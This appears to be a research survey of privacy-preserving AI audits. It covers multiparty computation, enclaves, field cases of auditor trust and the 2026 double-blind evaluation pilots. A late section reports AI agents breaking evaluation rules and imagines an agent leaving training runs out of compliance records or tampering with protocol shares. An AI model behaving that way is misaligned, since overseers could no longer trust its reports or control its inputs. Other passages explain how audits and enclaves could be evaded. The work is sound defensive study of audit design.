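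Armadillo's privacy proof covers only a semi-honest server, though the server may collude with some participants. The protocol requires that dishonest and unresponsive participants together make up less than a third of all participants and less than a third of the committee. Ma and colleagues criticise two earlier single-server systems with input checks, RoFL and ACORN-detect, for claiming privacy against a malicious server without a formal proof.

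They also explain why the usual kind of proof fails for these systems. The simulator has to fabricate the participants' encrypted messages before it knows which participants will stay online. Afterwards, it changes the output of a hash function to make the messages fit. But with input checks, each participant has already committed to that output, so the simulator can't change it. This argument doesn't show how to attack the systems, and a different proof might still work for some other protocol.

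Armadillo completes a sum in three rounds of messages. With 1,000 participants, the server waits about 12 seconds in total for replies. ACORN-robust, an earlier protocol with the same guarantees, needs 9 to 13 rounds and 90 to 130 seconds of waiting. Computation adds 3 seconds for an Armadillo participant that enters about 1,000 numbers, 18 seconds for one that enters about 16,000, and less than 5 seconds for the server. The waiting times come from a simulated network, and Ma and colleagues estimated ACORN-robust's computing time by counting its operations, because its designers had never implemented it.

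Eight developers couldn't use Armadillo as it stands, because its committee needs more than 256 members with the settings in the experiments. Ma and colleagues chose 512. The developers also wouldn't gain much from its fewer rounds, since data centres drop out less often than phones. They could still use its range proofs in a protocol for a small group.

### A fairness check that trusts the auditor

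A private audit takes far more work than a sum because the parties have to compute every step of the model for each question. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *VerifyML*, built a two-party system for checking whether a hidden model is fair. For instance, a bank's customer might want to know whether a model that assesses loan applications makes more mistakes about one ethnic group than another.

The client enters test cases and learns the model's prediction for each one. It calculates each group's error rate locally and takes the largest difference between any two groups' rates. The model holder doesn't see the test cases. The client knows how the model's layers fit together but doesn't see the weights.

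A neural network alternates between multiplying numbers by its weights and applying a simple function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. VerifyML multiplies shares that carry authentication codes and uses garbled circuits for most of the simple function. With the 44-bit prime used in the experiments, a model holder that alters a number during the computation has less than a one in eight trillion chance of escaping detection.

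This protection works in only one direction, because Xu and colleagues assume that the model holder may be malicious but the client is semi-honest. This assumption saves a lot of work, since the client can choose the secret authentication key alone and garble the circuits without a cut-and-choose check. A malicious client could garble a circuit for a different function that makes the predictions reveal more about the weights.

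Xu and colleagues trust the client on the grounds that it needs a correct evaluation before it uses the model. That gives the client a reason not to spoil the result, but it could still want the weights. A bank's customer may have little use for them, but an auditor with links to a competitor, or a rival state, could find them very useful. Even a client that follows every step of the protocol receives all the individual predictions, which reveal more about the model than a single fairness score would.

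Xu and colleagues tested VerifyML on two workstations in the same laboratory and over a connection of about one gigabit per second between a PC and an Amazon server. They compared it with Overdrive, a general-purpose MPC system that they adapted to the same level of trust in the client. Both systems do most of their work in advance, by preparing the random numbers they need for multiplication. For a matrix of 128 × 4,096 weights, this preparation took VerifyML 117 seconds in the laboratory and 128 seconds over the connection to Amazon. Overdrive took 187 and 199 seconds and exchanged about eight times as much data.

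After the preparation, VerifyML was about 32 times faster than existing systems on LeNet and ResNet-18, two image-recognition networks that are small by today's standards. But the parties need newly prepared numbers for every test case. The matrix above has about half a million weights. If preparation time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with a billion weights would need more than two and a half days of preparation per test case.

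*PrivaDE* (2025) doesn't assume that either side is semi-honest. Its protocol is for data markets, where a buyer who is building a model wants to know how useful a dataset would be before paying for it. The buyer's model and the seller's data are both secret, much as in an audit. To stay practical, the protocol scores only a representative part of the data, splits up the computation of the model's predictions, and allows leakage up to an explicit bound. An auditor might accept a similar leak of a few test questions, which it could replace, but a developer is less likely to accept a leak of its weights.

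### Tying an audit to the model that customers use

VerifyML checks that the model holder behaves correctly during a run, but the model holder could still enter a fair model and sell an unfair one. Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, address this with Arc, a system that issues receipts when people train or use a model. An audit can then take place long afterwards and still use the same data and the same model. It works in four steps:

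1. Before training, each data owner commits to its dataset. The computers that will train the model check that the data they receive match the commitments.
2. After training, these computers commit to the finished model and sign the list of commitments. The data owners check the list and sign it too.
3. When a customer asks the model a question, the computers that run it add commitments to the question and the answer, and the model's owner signs the extended list. The customer keeps this as a receipt.
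4. If the customer later requests an audit, it presents the receipt and enters its question and answer again. The model's owner enters the model, and the data owners enter their data. The computers check everything against the receipt before they start the audit.

If the model's owner enters a different model in the last step, the check fails and all the computers can identify who is responsible. A customer can't demand an audit of an invented prediction, because the prediction wouldn't have a valid receipt. Customers can request only audits from an agreed list, which prevents them from using an audit to extract secrets of their choice. Arc therefore requires less trust in the auditor than VerifyML does.

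The hard part is checking a large model against a short commitment without revealing the model. Recomputing an ordinary hash under MPC would be very slow, so Arc treats the data as the coefficients of a polynomial. Suppose a data owner committed to 12, 30 and 8, which give the polynomial 12z + 30z² + 8z³. For the audit, the parties pick a random z, say 5, and evaluate the polynomial using the numbers the data owner now enters. Modulo 1009, the result should be 801. If the data owner has changed the 30 to 10, the result is 301.

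The data owner then has to prove that the polynomial it originally committed to has the same value at z = 5. If it has changed the numbers, it can't do this unless the two polynomials happen to agree there. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than three values of z, so the data owner escapes detection with a probability of at most 3 in 1009. With the larger primes used in practice, this probability is negligible. The value would reveal something about the data, so the data owner adds a random mask that it has also committed to.

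This calculation needs only additions and multiplications by public numbers, which each party can do on its own shares. For the largest model in the experiments, the checks and new commitments added 11 minutes to 5.4 days of training. Using hashes would have added 1.1 days, and using an older method that commits to every number separately would have added 16 weeks. A customer's receipt is 720 bytes regardless of model size.

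Arc's implementation produces its short commitments with a scheme called KZG, whose public parameters come from a secret number. Anyone who knows that number can forge proofs, so parties who distrust each other would have to generate the parameters together, in a way that nobody learns the number unless all of them collude. Lycklama and colleagues mention another type of commitment that would avoid this step but takes longer to check for large inputs.

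An auditor could use Arc to check whether a developer has swapped models by buying access under another name, collecting receipts for some of the answers, and then demanding an audit of the model that produced them. This would work only if the developer served its customers through Arc. The developer could still offer a second service without receipts, and data owners could enter false training data from the start.

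A developer can issue receipts without running its service under MPC, because Arc also allows a single computer to train or run the model in the ordinary way if it supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it did so correctly. That computer sees the questions, however, so if it belongs to the developer, the proof protects the model but not the test set. Such an audit would suit public questions, but an auditor with secret questions still needs MPC or an enclave.

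The audits that Lycklama and colleagues tested are also quite different from a test for dangerous abilities. One makes many copies of a customer's input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them, and reports whether the answer stayed the same often enough. A related audit tests whether the model treats similar people alike. Two others measure which training examples or input features most influenced a prediction. All of these require many calculations with the model, so they take much longer than a single prediction.

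### Semi-honest and malicious running times

Lycklama and colleagues also measured how much longer training takes when the protocol has to withstand a malicious party. They used three computers and protocols that tolerate one dishonest party among the three. They tested on a local network with a round-trip time of 0.5 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 12 gigabits per second, and on a simulated long-distance network with 80 milliseconds and 2 gigabits per second. The table gives the time for a complete training run, without the receipts.

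| Model | Parameters | Local, semi-honest | Local, malicious | Long-distance, semi-honest | Long-distance, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting incomes | 3,000 | 2 minutes | 14.7 minutes | 5.9 hours | 2.1 days |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 431,000 | 2 hours | 14.6 hours | 4.3 days | 6.1 weeks |
| Recognising objects in photos | 3.9 million | 15.2 hours | 5.3 days | 4.6 weeks | 48.6 weeks |
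| BERT, a language model | 85 million | 5.4 days | 4.2 weeks | 17.3 weeks | Not tested |

Protecting against a malicious party makes training 5 to 11 times slower. Moving the computers apart makes the semi-honest protocol about 20 to 180 times slower, because the parties exchange so many messages that they spend most of their time waiting for replies. Rival developers could save more time by putting their computers in the same building than by trusting each other to be semi-honest, but they would then have to guard the building against each other.

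Most of these figures are extrapolations. For the long-distance network and the malicious protocols, Lycklama and colleagues ran only a small part of the training and estimated the rest. This probably doesn't affect the comparison, because the differences between the columns are so large.

Lycklama and colleagues chose the three-party set-up because it allows the most efficient protocols, and they expect two-party protocols to be less efficient. A developer and an auditor could use the faster three-party protocols only if a third party, such as a regulator, ran one of the computers.

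### How far these prototypes are from a frontier model

BERT was already an old model when Lycklama and colleagues tested it, and they only fine-tuned it on 2,500 short texts. Frontier developers rarely publish the size of their models, but OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, about 2,000 times as many as this version of BERT.

The gap in training compute is even larger. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment. Fine-tuning BERT on 2,500 texts of 128 tokens therefore takes about 1.6 × 10^14 operations without MPC. The threshold in the Illinois audit law, 10^26 operations, is over 600 billion times as high. A training run of that size would take about nine billion years at the speed of the semi-honest protocol on the local network.

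An auditor doesn't need to repeat the training, and running a finished model takes much less computation than training it. PUMA, a 2023 protocol for three semi-honest parties, can run LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, at about five minutes per token. At that speed, a test with 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take almost five years, though the parties could shorten this by running many copies at once. Faster hardware and newer protocols also help, but GPT-3 was already 25 times larger than LLaMA-7B, and protection against malicious parties would add to the time.

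Cryptographic audits are more practical for small models, such as those that assess loan applications or screen a chatbot's answers for dangerous content. For larger models, parties willing to trust a chip can avoid most of the slowdown from cryptography by using an enclave, which works on the unencrypted model and questions.

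## Systems in use and field studies of how parties behave

Prototypes show how fast a protocol runs, but not whether its users will follow the rules. Organisations have used MPC on real data since 2008, mostly with semi-honest protocols. These systems show which organisations others were willing to trust with the servers, and why. Whether that trust was justified is harder to tell, because the organisations running the servers can pool their shares without leaving a trace. Ordinary audits provide better evidence about dishonesty, because researchers can repeat the measurements and compare the results.

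### Who ran the servers

In January 2008, Danish farmers used MPC to trade contracts for growing sugar beet. A contract gave a farmer the right and obligation to deliver a certain quantity to Danisco, Denmark's only sugar beet processor. The EU had cut its support for the crop, so the contracts needed to move to the farms that could use them most profitably. Each bidder entered the quantity it wanted to buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and the system had to find the price at which supply matched demand.

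*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, explains why the obvious auctioneers were unsuitable. Bids show how well a farm is doing, and Danisco might have used that information when it renegotiated the contracts. But Danisco administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts, so an auction without Danisco wasn't acceptable either. A consultancy would have been very expensive. Instead, Danisco, the growers' association DKS and the researchers who built the system each ran one of three servers.

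The farmers' computers split every bid into encrypted shares. On January 14, the three hosts connected their laptops to the same local network, and each unlocked its shares with a key on a USB stick. Finding the price took only about 12 secure comparisons, since each one halved the range of possible prices. There were 1,229 bidders, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands.

According to Bogetoft and colleagues, none of the hosts seriously suspected the others of planning an active attack, and none wanted to be responsible for storing the bids. A semi-honest protocol allowed them to "choose not to know". The textbook semi-honest party tries to learn what it can from the data it receives, but these hosts had reasons to prefer not to see the bids. The collusion threshold was one, so any two hosts could have read every bid. Danisco had the most to gain from doing so. DKS was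 an unlikely accomplice because it represented the farmers, so the farmers' privacy depended mainly on the researchers refusing to collude with Danisco.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure pay gaps across the city's employers, but at first no third party would take the risk of receiving the raw salary data. In *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, Lapets, Jansen and colleagues describe the system Boston University built for the council. Each company adds a large random mask to each of its payroll totals and sends the masked totals to the university. The council gets the masks, encrypted so that the university can't read them. Subtracting the sum of the masks from the sum of the masked totals gives the true total for all companies.

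In 2017, the study covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the workforce in Greater Boston. It found that white women earned 75 cents for every dollar white men earned, and Hispanic women 49 cents.

If the university and the council pooled their data, they could read each company's payroll totals. Lapets and colleagues consider the semi-honest assumption appropriate when the two have no incentive to collude, for instance because both want the initiative to succeed. However, wanting a reliable study might also tempt them to look at individual figures if a total seemed wrong. The university is now extending the system to all of Massachusetts, where a new law requires employers with 100 or more employees to report wage data. In this version, an independent third party receives the masks, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work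 to Close, Wage Gaps*.

Some organisations specialise in being the independent host. Apple collects statistics from its users' devices using two servers, one of which it runs itself while a second organisation runs the other. Corrigan-Gibbs mentions Divvi Up, a non-profit whose only job is to run the second server in such systems. Such an organisation has little to gain from reading the data and would probably lose its reason to exist if anyone caught it colluding.

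One person may administer servers that different organisations host. In 2011, an association of Estonian technology companies used MPC twice to compare its members' profits, labour costs and other figures. Three member companies hosted the servers. *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* (Talviste, 2015) reports that these companies lacked the resources for separate administrators, so one person looked after all three servers and could have reconstructed every company's figures. The association later decided it didn't need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method.

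The system closest to a compliance check never went into use. Estonia was losing more than €220 million a year to value-added tax (VAT) fraud. In 2013, the government proposed a law requiring companies to report their invoices for every partner with whom they traded more than €1,000 a month. The president blocked it, partly because it would create a database of almost all of Estonia's business secrets. Researchers at the company Cybernetica then worked with the Tax and Customs Board on a prototype that would analyse the invoices under MPC and show the board only which companies looked suspicious.

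In *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*, Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues proposed three hosts: the tax board, the Estonian Traders Association, and a registry agency under the Ministry of Justice. The tax board had a legal duty to protect the data, and the association's members owned it. However, two of the three hosts would have belonged to the state. Fast three-party protocols generally protect inputs against one curious host but not against two working together, so a company that feared the government as a whole would have had less protection than it might expect from three hosts.

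### Whether anyone could notice a false figure

The Danish system had no explicit protection against cheating bidders. Bogetoft and colleagues had designed a check that would reject malformed bids, but thought the risk too small to justify the extra computation. To submit a malformed bid, a bidder would have had to take apart the program that prepared the bids and write a replacement.

Farmers could still enter any valid bid, but their bids were binding. A farmer who offered to buy 50 tons at the final price had to buy 50 tons, so the auction needed no outside check on what the farmer really wanted. A compute figure, unlike a bid, can be true or false, and entering 10 units does not limit a developer to 10 units.

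The Boston study asks companies for facts and relies on them to report those facts correctly. Lapets and colleagues warn that one company's mistake affects the overall result, and that it is often impossible to recover from an incorrect submission. A company can correct its own submission if it notices the error in time, but nobody else can see which figure is wrong.

In a sister project in March 2018, nine large and mid-sized companies used a version of the system to add up their spending with local minority-owned businesses and related figures. One company's figure exceeded the largest number the software could handle, 2^32 − 1 (about 4.3 billion), so the researchers had to rebuild the shares with a larger modulus during the collection. This revealed that the company's figure was above the old limit, which outsiders could already infer from its public earnings reports. A figure that was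 wrong by a factor of ten but within the limit would not have caused an error.

Companies in these studies had little reason to lie, because the published result names no company and each contributes only a small part of it. But under a compute cap, a false figure from one large developer can change the result from a fail to a pass. The apparent good conduct of the Boston companies is therefore weak evidence about what AI developers would do.

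Only the Estonian prototype had a real check on false inputs. Every sale between two companies should appear in both companies' tax declarations, but the seller can lower its tax by understating the sale and the buyer by overstating it. The prototype compares the two figures without revealing them. If a seller reports €10,000 in sales to a buyer that reports €30,000 in purchases from it, the prototype marks the buyer as a risk. It then marks the companies that trade with a risky one, which include the seller. Another rule flags companies whose listed sales invoices add up to only a small share, such as 30%, of their declared sales.

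Comparing records cannot reveal a sale that both the buyer and the seller leave out. This could happen in Estonia, where some companies existed only to help others evade VAT. But an ordinary buyer would lose its tax deduction by not reporting the purchase. A compute agreement could use the same method only if another party, such as a cloud provider, also recorded each developer's compute and had no reason to understate it.

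The tax board accepted that MPC would protect companies better than existing technology, but its analysts objected that the other hosts would have to know which calculations they were running. The board kept its methods for finding fraud secret, and one of the hosts would have represented the companies it was checking. MPC can hide a calculation by treating its rules as another private input, but this was too slow. Even without hiding the calculations, Bogdanov and colleagues estimated that processing one month of invoices would take ten days on hardware costing about €20,000, compared with three days for the board's existing processing of VAT returns.

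Parliament passed a revised law that the president did not block, and the board then developed an unencrypted system. Speed soon became less of an obstacle. Siim (2016) reported in *Sharemind* that by 2016 the same software platform could run a fraud analysis on 100 million tax records in the cloud for a few hundred dollars. Faster software would not have settled the disagreement about secret rules, and AI audits face a similar conflict over the auditor's secret questions.

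### Auditors who work for the companies they audit

Protocols for private audits protect the developer and the auditor from each other. If the two work together to deceive the public, even a protocol designed to withstand malicious parties does not protect the public, because neither participant is honest.

This had been happening on a large scale in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit to its regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the pollution. On paper, the rules were strict. Auditors could lose their licences for false reports, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

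An audit cost a plant about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. The measurements alone would often have cost more than that, so at least some auditors can't have taken them all. Plants and auditors told researchers that a plant could get a report for as little as 10,000 rupees.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. In one group, 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

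1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. They paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund, whatever the report said. This was enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places.
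4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of the ordinary audits without warning the auditors. The table compares the two groups at that point.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed audits |
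|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors in the reformed group concealed about one in seven violations, compared with about two in three for ordinary auditors.

The false readings clustered just below the limit. For soot and other particles in the air, 73% of the ordinary auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range, and 59% were above the limit. An auditor who invents a reading in that range keeps the plant out of trouble without making it look suspiciously clean. In the reformed group, 39% of the auditors' readings still fell there, compared with 14% of the rechecks, so some auditors probably kept inventing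 figures.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the new rules. The same firms behaved differently depending on who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone might check, so the reform did not succeed just by attracting more honest auditors. Such variation is a problem for any protocol that permanently classifies a party as semi-honest.

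Six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than those in the other group, mainly because the worst polluters had cut back. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this pattern arose because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

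The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. But the pollution levels auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without rechecks, for example, would have left auditors free to take the money and still sell a favourable report.

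### What carries over to AI audits

AI auditors, like pollution auditors, have an incentive to please the clients who pay them. Illinois bans payments to AI auditors that depend on the result, but an auditor still has a reason to be lenient if the developer decides who gets next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and urge research into other ways of paying auditors. The Gujarat results support both proposals, and suggest that strict rules achieve little if nobody repeats the auditors' work.

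Random assignment will be harder for AI, since it requires a pool of qualified auditors who can replace each other. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and developers could reasonably object to a randomly chosen auditor with ties to a competitor. Rechecking one audit in five would also make little sense with only a few developers. A second auditor could instead repeat a random fifth of the tests in every audit.

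These repeat tests could be more exact than the ones in Gujarat. A plant's emissions change from day to day, so an honest reading can differ from a recheck ten days later. Because a model's weights stay the same unless somebody changes them, a developer's commitment to the weights lets a second auditor test exactly the same model, and a large difference in the scores can't be due to an update. Running the repeat test under MPC or in an enclave would avoid showing the weights to another organisation.

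Pollution auditors agree on how to measure pollution, but two competent AI auditors may get different results because they ask questions differently or one gives the model better tools. Paying them for agreement could then punish the auditor who found more. An auditor in Gujarat knew that the engineering college's measurement would be treated as the truth, but if an AI auditor is checked against a second auditor known to be careless, the safest way to earn a bonus is to be equally careless. Bonuses would therefore suit routine tests with fixed questions better than open-ended searches for dangerous behaviour.

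The experiment also relied on a regulator that could impose serious penalties. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants. Duflo and colleagues point out that plants will cut pollution only if truthful reports lead to penalties that cost more than the clean-up. A national regulator could put AI developers in the same position, but two rival states have no authority above them to assign auditors, hold the central fund or act on the findings.

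### Correct scores and selective reporting

A developer can mislead the public by running many tests and publishing only the best result, even if its inputs are true, the auditor is honest and everyone follows the protocol. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Singh and colleagues (2025) on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. One frontier lab had tested 27 private variants of its models there and then published the top scorer.

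All 27 scores could be correct, but if the variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest would average about two standard deviations above their true level. The effect can be larger on a pass-or-fail test, where a model with a 5% chance of passing by luck has a 75% chance of passing at least once in 27 independent attempts.

This kind of selection happens after the computation, when somebody draws a conclusion from its output. An MPC protocol would compute all 27 scores correctly and keep the models secret, but that secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to find out how many models were tested. An auditor knows how many tests it has run, but not whether the developer has hired other auditors and discarded their reports. The parties could prevent this by registering every test in a public log before it starts and agreeing to count any unpublished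 result as a failure.

Trask and colleagues also cite a study by Xu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that designed VerifyML. The study found strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models examined. A developer that intends to keep an auditor's questions out of its training data may still leak them by accident, because logs get copied and different teams reuse them.

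### When a company's own software breaks the rules

In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of AI agents that had broken the rules of an evaluation. An honest organisation can therefore run software that breaks the rules.

In a protocol, a party is whatever controls the input and sends the messages. Suppose developer B's managers intend to report all 30 units of compute, but an agent that maintains the usage records leaves out a training run. B then enters 10 units, even though its managers followed every step. If an agent with access to B's server alters a share, the other developers are dealing with a malicious party, whatever B's managers intended. A good reputation or a long business relationship is evidence about the people in a company, but much weaker evidence about agents the company installed last month.

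The penalty calculation for covert parties assumes that whoever decides to cheat also fears the fine. A fine on B gives its managers a reason to supervise their agents, but it may have no direct effect on what an agent does. Honest managers could also be accused on the basis of a valid certificate of cheating, so an agreement should probably specify how to treat deviations that a company didn't intend, and require the company to keep the logs needed to investigate them.

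The number of parties that might misbehave together also changes. If five of the eight developers let agents built on the same model run their servers, a single flaw in that model could leave the group without an honest majority, even if the companies compete and never communicate. Counting companies would then overstate the number of independent parties, as counting servers did in Estonia when one person administered all three.

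Developers can reduce these risks by keeping agents away from the machines that hold shares and keys, and by using protocol software short enough for people to check in full. They can also choose a protocol designed to withstand malicious parties, even if they trust each other's managers, though this wouldn't protect the usage records that B's figure comes from.

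## Pilots in which AI developers and evaluators kept secrets from each other

Because large language models run very slowly under MPC, AI developers and evaluators who wanted to test one while keeping secrets from each other have used enclaves instead. The enclave serves as the trusted third party of the ideal world, if the chip is as secure as its maker intended.

### A rehearsal with public data

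In 2024, the AI developer Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) and OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tested whether two organisations could run an evaluation while keeping secrets from each other. Neither side risked any secrets in the test. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the openly available model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's own models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for AISI's confidential test sets.

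Each organisation set up a server that held its asset and a mock version with invented contents in the same format. A researcher used the mock versions to write the evaluation code and attached rules on how the code could use the real assets. Once both organisations had reviewed and signed the code, the servers sent the model and the dataset to an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. The enclave returned the result to the researcher and shut down.

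With everyone on the same call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing and approving the computation. A real evaluation would need far more computing than this one, which used five rows of data. It would also take longer to approve, because the code may contain things the developer doesn't want to show.

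The pilot didn't solve that problem. AISI's side could see GPT-2's whole architecture (how its layers fit together), and many developers keep the architecture of their best models secret. Trask and colleagues also expected larger systems to leak information in new ways. When a model runs on many chips, the timing of the traffic between them may reveal something about its design.

### The first tests with real secrets

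OpenMined kept developing its software, PySyft, and gained a government partner. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced on March 27 that the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation will work with OpenMined on evaluations in which the data, models or benchmarks have to stay confidential. The agreement covers research that will inform voluntary standards, but it doesn't commit any developer to a test.

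The first tests with real secrets on both sides followed that summer. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced them for Google DeepMind on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, two evaluators tested it. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, went first and used prompts from the engineering consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts, which are designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

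AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for each language. For this test, MLCommons provided prompts on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from a reserve that no model had ever processed, so the evaluators had secrets to protect.

Google did not put its most valuable model at risk. Isaac and colleagues call the tested model "frontier class", but Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* lists a preview version from more than a year before the announcement. The test machine had a single graphics chip with 80 GB of memory. The weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, according to FAR.AI's workshop summary *AViD Workshop 2026*. Two terabytes of weights alone would fill 25 such chips. In *Double Blind Evals*, the technical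 report on the 2026 tests, Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of many chips as the next step.

The technical report gives no scores, so the public cannot learn from the tests how safe the model is. The tests are still evidence that a developer and an evaluator can agree on such a procedure and complete it.

### From attestation to result

Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps. With Google and AVERI as the two sides, it goes as follows:

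1. Google gathers the model's weights and the code that runs the model. AVERI gathers its prompts and evaluation code.
2. One side rents an enclave from a cloud provider and starts it with PySyft and an operating system that doesn't allow remote logins. This side can switch the enclave off, but has no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation, which contains signed hashes of its software, and compares these with the hashes it expects.
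4. If the two sides' programs have to fit together closely, the sides exchange mock versions of the model or the prompts. They can skip this step if they use a standard interface.
5. Each side uploads its secret assets and its code. It may black out parts of the code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. Once the enclave has both approvals, it runs the code and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

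The enclave for the AVERI test ran on Google Cloud and combined an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100. Only AVERI received the model's responses, which its staff decrypted and assessed. This also addresses a problem with two-party protocols, in which a developer that sees a failing score first can break off the audit. Google could have switched off the machine, but only without seeing the responses.

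Most of the security depends on the attestation. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The maker also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, and the chip signs the list of hashes.

AVERI has to rule out two tricks. Somebody could show it an old report from before the software changed, so AVERI sends the enclave a fresh random number, which the signed report has to include. Somebody could also show it a real report from one machine while sending AVERI's prompts to another. To prevent this, the enclave creates a new pair of keys when it starts and puts the public one in the report. AVERI uses this key to set up the encrypted connection, so only the enclave that produced the report can read what AVERI sends.

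A matching hash proves that the enclave is running a particular piece of software, but not that the software is harmless. Outsiders therefore need to be able to build the software from published source code and get the same hash. AVERI doesn't have to do this itself, because if several organisations rebuild the software, one honest organisation that gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

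Code review is harder, because the code that runs a model may contain trade secrets. But even a secret model consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that open-source libraries provide and that don't send data anywhere. With PySyft, Google can black out how its code combines these operations, and a checking program confirms that the hidden lines call only operations on an approved list, so AVERI knows that those lines can't open a network connection.

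The check doesn't reveal what the hidden code computes. A neural network needs only additions and multiplications, so code that passes could contain any model. If Google received part of the output, the code could also leak prompts without a network connection by encoding them in the model's answers. Sending the answers only to AVERI prevents this.

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from using an enclave at less than 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post and did not test it in the pilot. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite other benchmarks in which the slowdown was below 7%. Even if these figures were several times too low, enclaves would still be fast enough for most audits. As in 2024, the human work took longer than the computation, and Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main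 obstacle to wider use.

### Who would have to collude

AVERI could protect its prompts without trusting Google or any outsider by using a two-party MPC protocol that withstands malicious parties. An enclave is much faster because it replaces this protection with trust in two outside companies, the cloud operator that has the machine and the chip maker that can certify keys. The operator doesn't know the chip's secrets, but if the two companies worked together, they could certify an ordinary computer as an enclave, read everything the parties sent it and sign any result they liked.

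Counting participants therefore gives the wrong collusion threshold for an enclave, though it works for a secure sum. Eight developers who used an enclave could all be honest and still lose their secrets to the operator and the chip maker. If the chip and its software were sound, seven of them could collude against the eighth and learn nothing beyond the output. If the enclave failed, the parties would lose both privacy and correctness, and they might never notice.

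A dishonest operator doesn't need the chip maker's cooperation if the chip maker mishandles the keys it uses for certificates or if a chip's secrets leak. A government could also order an operator and a chip maker in its jurisdiction to cooperate. Google, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, so a rival of the United States would have little reason to treat them as independent. Researchers have also published physical attacks on enclaves. Current designs typically offer only limited protection against these attacks, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

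In the 2026 tests, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and took part in checking the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Google's services to sign and verify the report required others to trust Google more. They list two further weaknesses. First, Google couldn't run Gemini with open-source components alone, because replacing its proprietary ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could neither inspect all the code nor check all of it against the approved list, a limitation it knew about and accepted. Second, nobody could reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, because they used Google's private signing keys as inputs, although the source code was public and outsiders had validated the build process.

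These weaknesses matter because AVERI had to protect its prompts from Google. In principle, a dishonest Google could have stolen them without a chip maker's help, by hiding a function that copies prompts in the code AVERI couldn't inspect, or by vouching for an enclave with altered software. The model server communicated with the rest of the software through local connections that don't use a network, which would have made copying harder. Google also had little to gain from stealing prompts in a demonstration meant to build trust, but it would have more to gain in a mandatory audit that could block a model's release.

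| Arrangement | Who could read the evaluator's prompts | Who could falsify the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
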